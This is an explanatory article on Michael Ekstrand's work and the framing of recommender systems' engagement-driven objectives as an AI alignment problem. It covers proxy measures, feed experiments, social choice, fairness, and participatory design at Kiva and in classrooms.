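# Michael Ekstrand on recommender systems as a case of the AI alignment problem

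## Why call a recommender system's faults an alignment problem?

Recommender systems are software that selects and orders items for a person, such as the posts in a feed, the next video, or the products on a shop's front page, often without a search query. The largest platforms have billions of items but can fit only a handful on a screen, so the designers' choices determine much of what people read, hear and buy. Some researchers treat the question of what these systems ought to do as a case of the AI alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act as people intend. Michael Ekstrand, an information scientist at Drexel University in Philadelphia, has endorsed that view, which he came to through measuring the quality of recommendations.

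Ekstrand received his doctorate from the University of Minnesota in 2014 and maintains LensKit, an open-source library for recommender systems. According to his Drexel University staff page, *Michael Ekstrand*, his work aims for systems that promote "a just, equitable and well-informed society". In 2018 he won a US National Science Foundation grant to study, among other things, how recommenders respond to biases in their input data, according to his speaker biography from TU Wien DIGHUM, *Michael Ekstrand*. A recommender's average score over all users mostly reflects the biggest groups, and in *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) called for evaluations that show how well a system meets the needs of everyone who uses it. This concern is close to the alignment problem because the average score can rise without any benefit to the people it leaves out.

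### How a large recommender works

The fullest technical account Ekstrand co-wrote is *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a long synthesis by 21 authors. It describes a simplified design that shares its main features with many products but matches no single one.

A recommender system starts with a pool of items. A newspaper may produce all of its own items, a music service gets them from publishers, and a social network gets them from its users. The first step is moderation, in which people and software remove items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user at this moment. This step is quick and deliberately overinclusive. A model then ranks the candidates by scoring each one. Many systems finish with re-ranking,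 which compares the top items with one another to avoid, for example, a list of ten good videos about the same football match.

Most of the personalisation happens in the ranking step. In outline, the score of one item is often a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will respond in a particular way, for instance by sharing the item. Each s is another kind of signal, such as the credibility of the source. The w's and v's are weights, which people either set by hand or find by picking a target and running a tuning procedure to reach it.

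The weights a recommender gives to likes and replies can change which post it ranks first. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model predicts a user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01, and will like post B with probability 0.04 and reply to it with probability 0.03. If a like and a reply count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.34, so B comes first even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same.

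A system's objective is the quantity that people build or train it to maximize. In a recommender, the objective enters through the weights, the choice of which responses to predict, and the measure a team uses to decide whether to keep a change it has tried on a small group of users. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) write in *Recommending With, Not For* that a recommender model's behaviour follows in large part from its objective functions and from the evaluations its designers use to assess and improve it.

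In January 2026 the social network X published the code behind its For You feed, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). xAI's *X algorithm*, the documentation for the code, explains that the feed draws posts both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A single model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted combination of those predictions. The engineers report that they have eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics. The model therefore does work that engineers' rules used to do, but somebody still has to decide which behaviours to predict and how much each one counts.

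Stray and colleagues define "engagement" more tightly than is usual in media and marketing, as a set of behaviours that users produce in the normal course of using a platform and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Clicks, shares and viewing time qualify, but survey answers do not, since filling in surveys is not normal use. People may be wrong about the correlation, and a behaviour counts even if they think it correlates with value only to the platform.

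In the 2022 version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues wrote that most recommenders "optimize" some form of engagement at their core. In the 2023 journal version, they changed the verb to "prioritize". Both versions add that recommenders take account of many other signals. Ziv Epstein, who studied X's feed as a researcher at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees with You* that engagement dominates because it is easy to measure. It serves as a proxy for something harder to measure.

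### How the alignment idea reached recommenders

In AI research, alignment means making a system act as its designers and users intend, even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case. Stray and colleagues take this definition from a 2019 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield. Nobody can write down the right ten items for each of a hundred million people on each day of the year, so designers write down an objective and leave an optimisation procedure to find the selections that raise it. If the objective omits something they cared about, the procedure does nothing to protect it. A better optimiser does not help, and may make matters worse, because it is better at finding selections that score well for the wrong reasons.

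Researchers began using the phrase "AI alignment" around 2016 for the dangers of future, highly capable systems, according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński's *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026). A handful of people then applied it to recommenders. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made the case in an online post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written for effective altruists, who aim to do the most good per unit of effort. *What are you optimizing for?*, a later workshop paper by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, used the term "recommender alignment problem". The 2021 version (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues) also lists Vendrov and Nixon, with a footnote explaining that their employer had kept their names off earlier versions. Ekstrand did not co-write either version.

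In the general value alignment problem, a system should act in line with the values of its principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. Their definition for recommender systems has three principals instead of one. The system should serve the goals of its users, its designers and society as a whole, and these goals can conflict.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues start from the example of clickbait. Early recommenders often ranked items by how likely the user was to click, which rewarded eye-catching headlines regardless of the content. Designers responded with measures that are harder to game, such as how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the list. Later, companies including Facebook trained classifiers on clickbait examples labelled by hand, and these worked better than the hand-designed measures alone. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues find the same sequence in other cases, where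 designers identify a problem, operationalise it (turn it into something they can measure), and adjust the system until the measured amount falls or rises.

They are not satisfied with this routine, which deals with problems one at a time, often late, and favours those that designers and their friends happen to notice. One repair can also cause the next fault. Optimising for time spent in the app instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They want alignment research to provide methods for learning complicated values from the people concerned. These include interfaces through which users teach a system what they want, and judgements that users make after reflection, say on a summary of their past month's viewing. These methods were proposals, and the evidence in the 2021 paper is about the companies' repairs. Even that evidence is thin in places. Facebook,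 for instance, had changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions" but had published nothing on what the change did for users.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) classes a system that perfectly predicts and maximises engagement as misaligned, even though it describes that system as having succeeded at its task. The paper therefore concedes the point behind an obvious objection to calling such systems misaligned, which is that a recommender is working if it delivers the engagement its company wants.

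Whether that is a contradiction depends on what one means by alignment, and Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings. In the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend, so an effective engagement maximiser is aligned. In the second, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable social trends in the setting where people actually use it. Jha and colleagues place the complaints about recommenders here, and the same engagement maximiser may well be misaligned in this sense. The third meaning concerns powerful future systems that might escape human control, and has little to do with today's feeds.

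The recommender literature mostly uses "alignment" in its second sense, and the objection applies only to the first. There is still a drawback to the word. Jha and colleagues warn that its many meanings can hide disagreements about values behind what looks like a technical problem. A feed that serves its owner at its users' expense is at least partly a conflict of interest, which better optimisation will not settle. But the alignment vocabulary is useful for directing attention to the objective. People who think the fault lies there will ask why the system predicts clicks in the first place, instead of collecting more data to improve its predictions.

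Recommender researchers still use the word "alignment". *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) uses it for fitting recommendations to aims such as fairness, diversity or a newspaper's editorial values. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) object that developers train chatbots on users' immediate preferences as though these reliably indicated what benefits users over time. Stray and colleagues had similarly called most recommenders in use "myopic", which rank items by the user's predicted immediate response.

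### Values, and why not only harms

Alignment plays a smaller part in the synthesis Ekstrand co-authored than the title might suggest. Stray and colleagues list it as one of several frames for judging AI systems. Another is fairness, which concerns how benefits and harms fall on different people and groups. Integrity, as platforms use the term, concerns finding and moderating content that breaks the rules. Well-being, ethics and human rights are also frames, each with its own literature. Stray and colleagues do not try to reconcile these frames. They treat them all as concerned with values, which they define, in a phrase from value-sensitive design, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The journal version lists 32 values, from privacy to awe. Alignment supplies some of the paper's language and a sharp sense of how hard it is to specify objectives.

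People asked the authors why they wrote about values when harms might seem more urgent. In 2022, the authors gave two answers. The first is that avoiding harm is only part of ethics; the standard principles of biomedical ethics also include doing good. The second, which is the better argument, is about engineering. Prohibitions can only filter items out, and a recommender also has to rank what is left. The designers of a news recommender could follow a rule against false stories and still not know which of the thousands of true stories to put at the top. Anyone who says that a feed should not optimise for engagement therefore also needs to say what it should optimise for.

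A platform could do without an objective and show posts newest first, which is a real option for a service built on following people. But Stray and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for Netflix or Spotify, and that purely chronological feeds favour recent items and can fill up with spam. Even chronological order benefits some posts over others, and someone has to justify using it.

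The introduction to the journal version omits the passage on values and harms, but the idea still appears in its discussion of law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess every year the risks they pose. The authors call this approach relatively narrow, partly because it considers only potential harms.

In 2022 they disclaimed any general theory of recommender value alignment, and in the journal version's conclusion they write that it is "too early" for one. They say they are interested in what the builders of large commercial recommenders can do now or soon. They work through the example of a news service that wants its readers to see more political perspectives, from choosing a measure of diversity to protecting the gain against later changes. The procedure starts after somebody has decided that diversity should come first. They leave how to make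 that decision, with everyone it affects, as an open problem.

The mix of authors helps explain this practical bent. Jonathan Stray led the work, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley. His co-authors in 2022 included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, people from civil society groups such as the Partnership on AI, and academics in law, psychiatry and computer science. Hadfield-Menell linked the group directly to alignment research. The platform staff make the account of how recommenders work more credible, since companies publish little about it and the authors say they drew on their own experience. Their involvement may also have made the group less likely to ask whether a given commercial recommender should exist at all.

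Ekstrand was eighth of the paper's 21 authors, and ninth of 22 in the journal version. Nobody outside the group can tell which sentences he wrote. As a co-author he put his name to the definition of engagement, the remarks on alignment and the argument about harms, but it would be wrong to call them his theory. His own research is easiest to see in the pages on fairness, which cite it for the point that serving one group of users better doesn't have to mean serving another worse. He had already written a survey, *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, with Anubrata Das, Robin Burke and Fernando Diaz.

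*Recommending With, Not For* is a safer guide to Ekstrand's views because he is its first author, though he has five co-authors on this paper too. Ekstrand and colleagues complain that current practice "overwhelmingly emphasizes the designers' notions" of what makes a recommender good for its users and for society. They cite the synthesis on the need to draw values from a wide range of perspectives, and add that the field has few examples of this.

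## What goes wrong when clicks and viewing time stand in for value?

Ekstrand argued against relying on clicks several years before he joined the synthesis. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) complained that the people who build recommenders watch their users closely but rarely listen to them. By behaviourism they meant a group of habits among developers, who preferred to train their systems on clicks and purchases even where they could have had ratings. Developers also judged changes by A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions and compare what those users do, and seldom asked anyone what they thought of the result. When a user's words and actions disagreed, developers relied on the actions.

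Ekstrand and Willemsen, who works on human-technology interaction at Eindhoven University of Technology, grant that users produce behavioural data without extra effort and that it predicts their future behaviour very well. Xavier Amatriain had said, based on his time at Netflix, that such data beats explicit ratings "almost always", and Ekstrand and Willemsen were interested in the exceptions. Neil Hunt, also of Netflix, had described one in a 2014 keynote. The company's key measure was whether people watched, which could not distinguish users who got value from the service from those who were addicted to it.

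Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible reasons why people often say one thing and do another. Users may not understand their own desires, in which case a system is right to ignore what they say. Or they may dislike what they do and want to change, in which case recommendations based on past behaviour will reinforce the habit. Someone who asks for less angry political content but keeps opening it could fit either description, and more click data won't help tell which because the clicks look the same in both cases.

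The difference matters most when people want a recommender to help them change, such as by eating better or using less energy. Such a system has to predict "what they should choose", and their current choices are a poor guide to that. The user's own goal sets the standard, so "should" is less paternalistic than it sounds, but the system has to ask what the goal is. Willemsen and two colleagues had already designed an energy-saving recommender that works this way. It places measures on a scale of difficulty, with switching off the lights near the easy end and buying an efficient washing machine further up. It places users on the same scale so that it can suggest a step within their reach. A system that only predicted current behaviour would keep suggesting measures the household already takes.

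The paper is four pages long and mostly argument. Its clearest evidence that listening to users improves recommendations is a news recommender called Buzzr, which did better when it drew on the feeds users had subscribed to than on a broader pool. Ekstrand and Willemsen want users' stated wishes to count alongside behavioural data and expert judgement, which raises the question of how much weight those wishes should get.

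### How much should an answer count?

In an invented example, a model has predicted how likely one user is to click on each of two items, share it, and say in a survey that it was worth their time.

| | Click | Share | "Worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Item B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

If a click has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 2, A scores 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.40 and B scores 0.20 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.26. A ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to call B worth their time. If the survey answer is added with a weight of w, A scores 0.40 + 0.20w and B scores 0.26 + 0.60w, so B overtakes A when w exceeds 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35.

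No amount of data can determine whether w should be 0.2 or 0.5. A team could try both values on some of its users and measure how many clicks it loses and how much the survey answers improve, but it would still have to decide how many clicks a better answer is worth. It could instead tune w to maximise another quantity, such as the share of users still using the service after six months, but then someone would have to choose that quantity.

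Stray and colleagues describe a similar approach that Smitha Milli and co-authors applied to Twitter in 2020. They assumed that when a user pressed the rarely used "see less often" button, the user did not value the tweet. They then used a statistical model of how users' actions depend on one another to infer how strongly likes, shares and views indicated value. The method replaces hand-picked weights with that single assumption about the button. Stray and colleagues conclude that designers must ultimately choose some signal to treat as the truth.

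### When a measure stops measuring

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or trust, and Stray and colleagues borrow their standards. The main one is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Researchers can check, for example, whether a measure covers every relevant part of the concept, whether it agrees with accepted measures of the same thing, and whether it differs from measures of other things. Viewing time does badly on the first check as a measure of well-being, because well-being includes health, friendships and a sense of purpose.

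A measure should also be reliable, meaning that repeating it or asking a second judge gives about the same result. Viewing time is easy to record exactly, but its meaning varies with circumstances. For example, the time people spend on an article can depend on whether it was the first one they opened from a list.

Goodhart's law says that even a good measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. The standard example is teachers who teach to the test. In a feed, this can happen in at least two ways. Writers learn what the system rewards, so a recipe site puts a long life story above the ingredients to keep readers scrolling. The ranking procedure will also turn up items that people view for a long time because they are confusing or upsetting, even when no one is trying to exploit the system. Stray and colleagues therefore advise teams to identify the gaps in a measure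 and keep watching them.

Measures can also be wrong for only some people. Stray and colleagues suppose that older users read more slowly than younger ones. Viewing time would then overstate older users' satisfaction. A team that compared age groups on this measure would conclude that its older readers were the best served, and would have no reason to check whether that was true.

Their last standard is legitimacy, meaning that the people affected can accept both the measure and the process that produced it. Even if two measures track the same outcome equally well, then, those people may find only one of them acceptable.

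### Asking people, and predicting what they would say

The obvious remedy is to use other kinds of data, and Stray and colleagues compare behaviour with two of them, surveys and human labels. Behavioural data is the most plentiful by many orders of magnitude, but it reflects cognitive biases, missing information and low expectations as well as what people want. With surveys, platforms can ask users about value directly. Facebook has asked whether posts were worth their time, and YouTube whether they were satisfied with past recommendations. But platforms can only survey a small fraction of users, only so often, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Human labels come from paid raters, users who report posts, or professionals. Sweden's public broadcaster, for instance, asks its editors to rate each story's importance, public service value and lifespan. Labels are expensive, raters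 disagree, and some of the work may damage raters' mental health.

Platforms have few survey answers, so they try to predict the rest. They ask a sample of users about particular items, train a model to predict the answers from those users' behaviour, and run the model for everybody. They include the predicted answer in the ranking score alongside the predicted clicks, as with "worth my time" in the example above. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already do this, and that it can improve user retention. Survey answers still count for less than engagement, partly because they are much rarer and harder to predict.

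Stray and colleagues regard these models as an emerging method of alignment, but warn that the predictions are proxies too. The 0.60 for item B is a guess about what someone would say, which is itself an imperfect sign of what they value. The guess is also based largely on behaviour, so it has some of the same faults as behavioural data. Goodhart's law applies too, because a system that picks the items with the highest predicted answers will tend to pick those the model has overrated. The only protection is to keep asking real people and comparing their answers with the predictions.

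### Who disappears into the average

A valid measure can still mislead if a team looks only at its average. Suppose a service has 900 users who mostly listen to pop and 100 who mostly listen to folk. A change raises the pop listeners' satisfaction from 0.70 to 0.72 and lowers the folk listeners' from 0.60 to 0.50. The average rises from 0.690 to 0.698, so the team keeps the change.

The remedy is distributional evaluation, in which a team reports results for different users or groups as well as the mean. This is in line with what Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues called for in 2018. The measure has to mean the same thing in each group, and viewing time would not if older people do read slowly. Stray and colleagues, citing the 2018 paper, say one cause of the disparities is that small or less active groups give a model less data to learn from.

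It is less obvious how to help a badly served group. An algorithm that forces equal results can do so by making things worse for the group that was doing well. Stray and colleagues doubt that this is the right tradeoff, because some listeners can gain without others losing, unlike musicians competing for places on a list. A company could instead have its engineers prioritize whatever the folk listeners are missing.

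### Does engagement ranking do harm?

In 2022, Stray and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether engagement ranking hurts people and found it mixed. A study of more than 2,000 college students linked social media use to greater life satisfaction, but a study that followed people over time linked it to slightly worse mental health. Americans who gave up social media for several weeks reported better well-being, and their views on political issues became slightly less polarised. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who gave it up for two weeks became more hostile to other ethnic groups, though the effect depended on how ethnically mixed their offline networks were.

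Experiments like these remove the whole platform, including contact with friends there, so they reveal little about the effects of ranking. Researchers who mapped the links between YouTube channels did not capture personalisation, and those who sent bots to click on one topic could not learn whether a feed changes people, because bots have no opinions to change. Stray and colleagues called the causal effect of recommenders on users a major open problem, and thought that experiments on the platforms themselves might be the only reliable way to study it. Several teams have since run large studies on real feeds, mostly without a platform's help.

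The clearest results concern what people see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, plus the ten newest from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

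Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, rating them 0.06 standard deviations above the newest tweets, but they rated its political choices 0.18 below. These ratings are good evidence for Ekstrand and Willemsen's claim that behaviour and stated wishes can differ, but they also limit the claim, since on most subjects the engagement ranking did no worse than chronological order. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39 per cent more toxic content and 32 per cent more polarising content in X's For You feed than in its chronological one.

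Effects on attitudes are smaller. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts in their feeds expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also fell with less exposure and rose with more while people were reading, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards.

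Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on the site. They also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed may therefore promote hostile posts because they are political and politics gets clicks. This complicates the usual explanation that hostility itself gets clicks.

In the largest test of alternatives, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. Many of the researchers, including Stray and Hadfield-Menell, also study recommender alignment. One alternative moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion, for example, and another inserted news from credible sources. Taken together, the five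 reduced dislike of the other party by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, and time on Facebook fell by about the same amount. The researchers changed the feeds with an extension that worked only on desktop computers and could not change what other people posted, so a platform that adopted such a ranking might see larger effects, but nobody has shown this.

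In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy and current events. Those who moved to the chronological feed did not shift back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after it was switched off. If they are right, earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram and found no political effect came too late to detect one. But the difference may also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand differ from those who had not. Neither switch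 had a significant effect on well-being or on dislike of the other party.

Users' own tastes also affect what they see and share. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) describes an experiment in India with a video platform similar to TikTok, whose algorithm is designed to maximise time spent. For a month, two million users got randomly chosen posts while six million kept the algorithm. The random feed cut the number of toxic posts people saw, mostly attacks on Muslims, by 27 per cent. But users became 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post they saw, the keenest consumers of such posts went looking for them, and political attitudes did not measurably change. Users who had previously seen the least toxic content saw more of it on the random feed, about 13 posts a month compared with 10 for similar users on the normal feed.

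Time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, which suggests that people prefer a personalised feed to a random one. Few would dispute that, but the drop can't show that time spent is the right thing to personalise for. A defender of engagement ranking who took it as proof that people value what the algorithm gives them would be assuming that time spent measures value, and Hunt's example called that assumption into question.

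On present evidence, engagement ranking substantially changes what people see and slightly changes what they think. Recent experiments on feeds have not detected an effect on well-being. The argument that clicks and viewing time are poor measures of value is better supported than the argument that ranking by them harms people.

### Stated preferences are biased too

Economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say. One reason is that people give answers that make them look good. They may say they want documentaries but watch something else, and in Ekstrand and Willemsen's first reading, the claim is wrong. Different groups also use survey scales differently, so an average of answers can mislead much as viewing time does.

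Milli and colleagues found a more troubling bias when they re-ranked each participant's tweets, about twenty per person, by whether that person had said they wanted to see similar tweets. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, so people had in effect asked for a feed that agreed with them. The pool was tiny, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so it may have held few civil tweets from opponents. None of these studies ranked a live feed by users' stated wishes, so we don't know whether a larger pool would help.

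None of this justifies going back to clicks alone. Ekstrand and Willemsen asked for stated wishes alongside behaviour, and two measures with different flaws are more useful than one because a team can investigate where they disagree. But a survey cannot supply the objective by itself. Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without giving people more tweets from their own side, but the researchers added the rule without any participant having asked for it.

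## Who should decide what a recommender system is for?

The researchers chose the rule against hostile tweets on other people's behalf, though it may be a good rule. The list of values in the 2022 synthesis raises the same problem on a larger scale, because somebody had to decide what to include. Stray and colleagues began with four existing compilations: a survey of AI ethics policy documents, a large BBC research project with users, and two documents from the engineering association IEEE. They added "techno-moral virtues" from philosophy, the feminist ethic of care, and African traditions of thought that emphasise the bonds among people. Finally, they added a few items of their own to ensure the list covered known issues such as polarisation.

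They took the draft to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of roughly 100 companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. About 40 people from its membership, all with an interest in recommenders, each chose a type of system, such as social media or news, and rated how much every value mattered for it. The participants also discussed the values in small groups at a workshop, and the authors revised the list and its definitions in response.

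The authors do not call their list universal. It includes civic engagement, environmental sustainability and tradition, but these did not stand out in the survey or the literature as particularly relevant to online platforms. People outside the AI world might have answered differently, for instance the residents of a quiet village that a travel recommender has filled with visitors. Ordinary users' views reached the list only indirectly, through sources such as the BBC's research.

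### Adding up preferences

A platform that asked everybody would still need a way to turn millions of answers into one policy. Economists call this the problem of social choice. In the version Stray and colleagues describe, each person has a utility function, which gives a number for how good each possible outcome is for them. It can include concern for others, such as a listener's wish that musicians get fair treatment. A social welfare function combines everyone's numbers into a single score, and the recommender should follow the policy with the highest expected score. Upvoting systems already do a crude version of this when they add up many people's votes to decide what someone else sees.

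Suppose an invented news site is choosing between two ranking policies, and somehow knows how good each would be for three groups.

| | Readers | Reporters | People in the news | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Policy Y | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

If the site maximises the total score, it picks X. If it maximises the lowest score, to protect whoever does worst, it picks Y. But if it overlooks the people in the news, X wins under both rules, because X's lowest score is then 8 and Y's is 6. Somebody therefore has to choose both the rule and the people to count before anyone can calculate which option is better.

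Stray and colleagues see two major difficulties in social choice. The first is that no way of combining preferences is neutral about values. Designers also decide what people get to vote on, and whether some rights should stand whatever the majority prefers. The second is finding out what people prefer. Formal methods, such as repeatedly asking someone which of two options they prefer, demand a lot of patience, and the answers can reflect missing information and low expectations, just as clicks do. People may also misstate their preferences to get a better result, and creators usually have a reason to claim that their work suits as many users as possible. Stray and colleagues mention user juries as a possible way forward, but say that nobody has developed them very far.

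Users and creators also need different kinds of fairness. Fairness to users concerns how well a system serves each person or group that receives recommendations. Fairness to creators concerns how it divides attention among the people whose work it recommends, and small differences in score can lead to large differences in attention. Suppose a model scores two songs at 0.80 and 0.79, and the song at the top of the list gets 60 per cent of the plays while the other gets 40. If the order never changes, the first song gets 50 per cent more plays for a score about 1 per cent higher. Several proposed algorithms would swap the order for some listeners, so that over many lists each song's share of attention matches its score.

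That only corrects a mismatch between scores and attention. Spotify goes further when it tries to give less popular artists exposure to counteract a market that favours superstars. This is a decision about what musical life should be like, and it can't be derived from scores or play counts.

### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand and colleagues would give more people a part in deciding what a recommender system is for. As they describe the usual process, designers spot an opportunity, try their ideas on stored data, sometimes show an early version to a few users, and then run an A/B test, perhaps with a survey. Users mostly come in late. They can react only to what the designers thought of, and only in ways the designers chose to measure. The design team's values therefore take priority, along with its view of what other people value.

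They argue that the problem is sharpest when a system is meant to do social good. A team that wants to make people better informed or less wasteful has to decide what counts as better. It may impose its answer on people who disagree, or harm the communities it meant to help.

Ekstrand and colleagues take their remedy from participatory design, which grew out of the Scandinavian labour movement, where researchers worked with trade unions to give workers influence over the technology in their workplaces. Power was central to the early projects, but people who write about participatory design today often overlook it. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish the "power to" do something with a finished system, such as using a slider for "less politics", from "power over" how people design and judge it. Participatory design is supposed to share this second kind of power.

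Ekstrand and colleagues describe four levels of participation. In consultation, designers informally ask people for opinions or preferences. In involvement, people get more substantial chances to contribute to decisions. In participation, people guide the design process and may even set its agenda. In co-production, people have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. Ekstrand and colleagues want recommender projects to reach at least the third level, and regard the fourth as the full form of their idea.

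Sharing power would change every stage of the work. When a group defines the problem, it should not assume that the answer is a recommender, and the first participants should be able to name others who should take part. The idea may also start outside the company, as when a collective of artists wants a system to help buyers find their work. During design, the group would decide where recommendations appear, which items qualify, what data the system may use, and whether users and creators can opt out.

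The group would also help write the objective functions. In the worked example about survey answers, readers and creators would have a say in the weight w, which engineers would normally set. Participants would help choose the test data and the measures of success, and help interpret the results. In full co-production, they would have as much authority as the designers to decide whether the system is fit to launch. After the launch, they would decide what the platform must monitor, review how the system behaves, and propose changes or removals.

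Designers lose the final say in this scheme, but they do not become mere "stenographers", since they know what is technically possible and what a design is likely to cause. Ekstrand and colleagues also hypothesize that people will trust a recommender more if they or their communities helped to make it. The researchers acknowledge that much of the work of adapting these methods to recommenders has yet to be done.

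### Lenders, borrowers and teachers

One of their cases is Kiva, an American non-profit that lets people lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world who have little access to finance. Kiva recommends loans to lenders, so its rankings affect who gets money. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023), in *The Many Faces of Fairness*, interviewed 23 Kiva employees about what fairness meant in their work. Robin Burke co-wrote both this study and *Recommending With, Not For*, but Ekstrand had no part in the interviews.

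The Kiva employees had at least four ideas of fairness. Some judged fairness by results and wanted loans that did the most good or carried the least risk. Some wanted equal opportunity for borrowers whom lenders overlook. Some talked about how lenders decide who deserves a loan, and others about Kiva's duties to each group. One employee said "We're responsible for who gets funded and who doesn't," rejecting the idea that the market takes its course.

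These ideas conflict in practice. The loans that do the most good are often risky, and lenders who lose money may leave, which hurts later borrowers. Women have less access to finance than men worldwide, but Kiva's lenders fund them more readily. A policy of equal opportunity could therefore favour women if it is meant to correct the worldwide gap, or men if it is meant to correct the gap on Kiva.

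The results did not include the views of lenders or borrowers. Smith and colleagues did pilot interviews with one lender and one employee of a local lending partner, but set them aside for a future study. Sonboli, Smith and colleagues had earlier interviewed users for *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021), which counts as consultation on the four-level scale. They used Kiva as the example and asked what explanations would help if it adopted a fairness-aware recommender.

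*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial at Kiva that went somewhat beyond interviews. Nine employees took part in three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, each with two one-hour sessions. They sketched search results for a new lender and recommendation emails for an existing one, and discussed what would make them as fair as possible to borrowers or to lenders. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market rotates its stallholders. Another worried about "playing God" and proposed that lenders decide at the start whether to search for themselves or let Kiva choose.

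Each group agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were how many lenders come back and how often loans that are close to expiry or nearly full are funded. Nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. The researchers now plan a dashboard where staff can follow a range of indicators and argue about them.

Lenders and borrowers were again left out. The researchers had no access to lenders' details for privacy reasons, and they expected logistical, linguistic and ethical difficulties in working with borrowers across the world. These obstacles are real, but Kiva is about as sympathetic a partner as researchers could hope for, and borrowers still had no say after some five years of collaboration.

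Ekstrand's own research includes a study of schoolteachers, who need real-world texts such as news articles for their classes. Ekstrand, Wright and Pera (2020), in *Enhancing Classroom Instruction with Online News*, first interviewed eight teachers. The teachers described paywalls, hours of searching and small budgets; one had $200 a year for materials. The researchers then built a news search tool called LITERATE, with filters for length and reading level, and watched 24 teachers use it. Many searched for abstract curriculum terms such as "solar system", when a term like "NASA" would have tied the topic to real events. Veteran teachers had reported fewer obstacles than new ones in the interviews, but experience made no meaningful difference to the number of searches in the laboratory.

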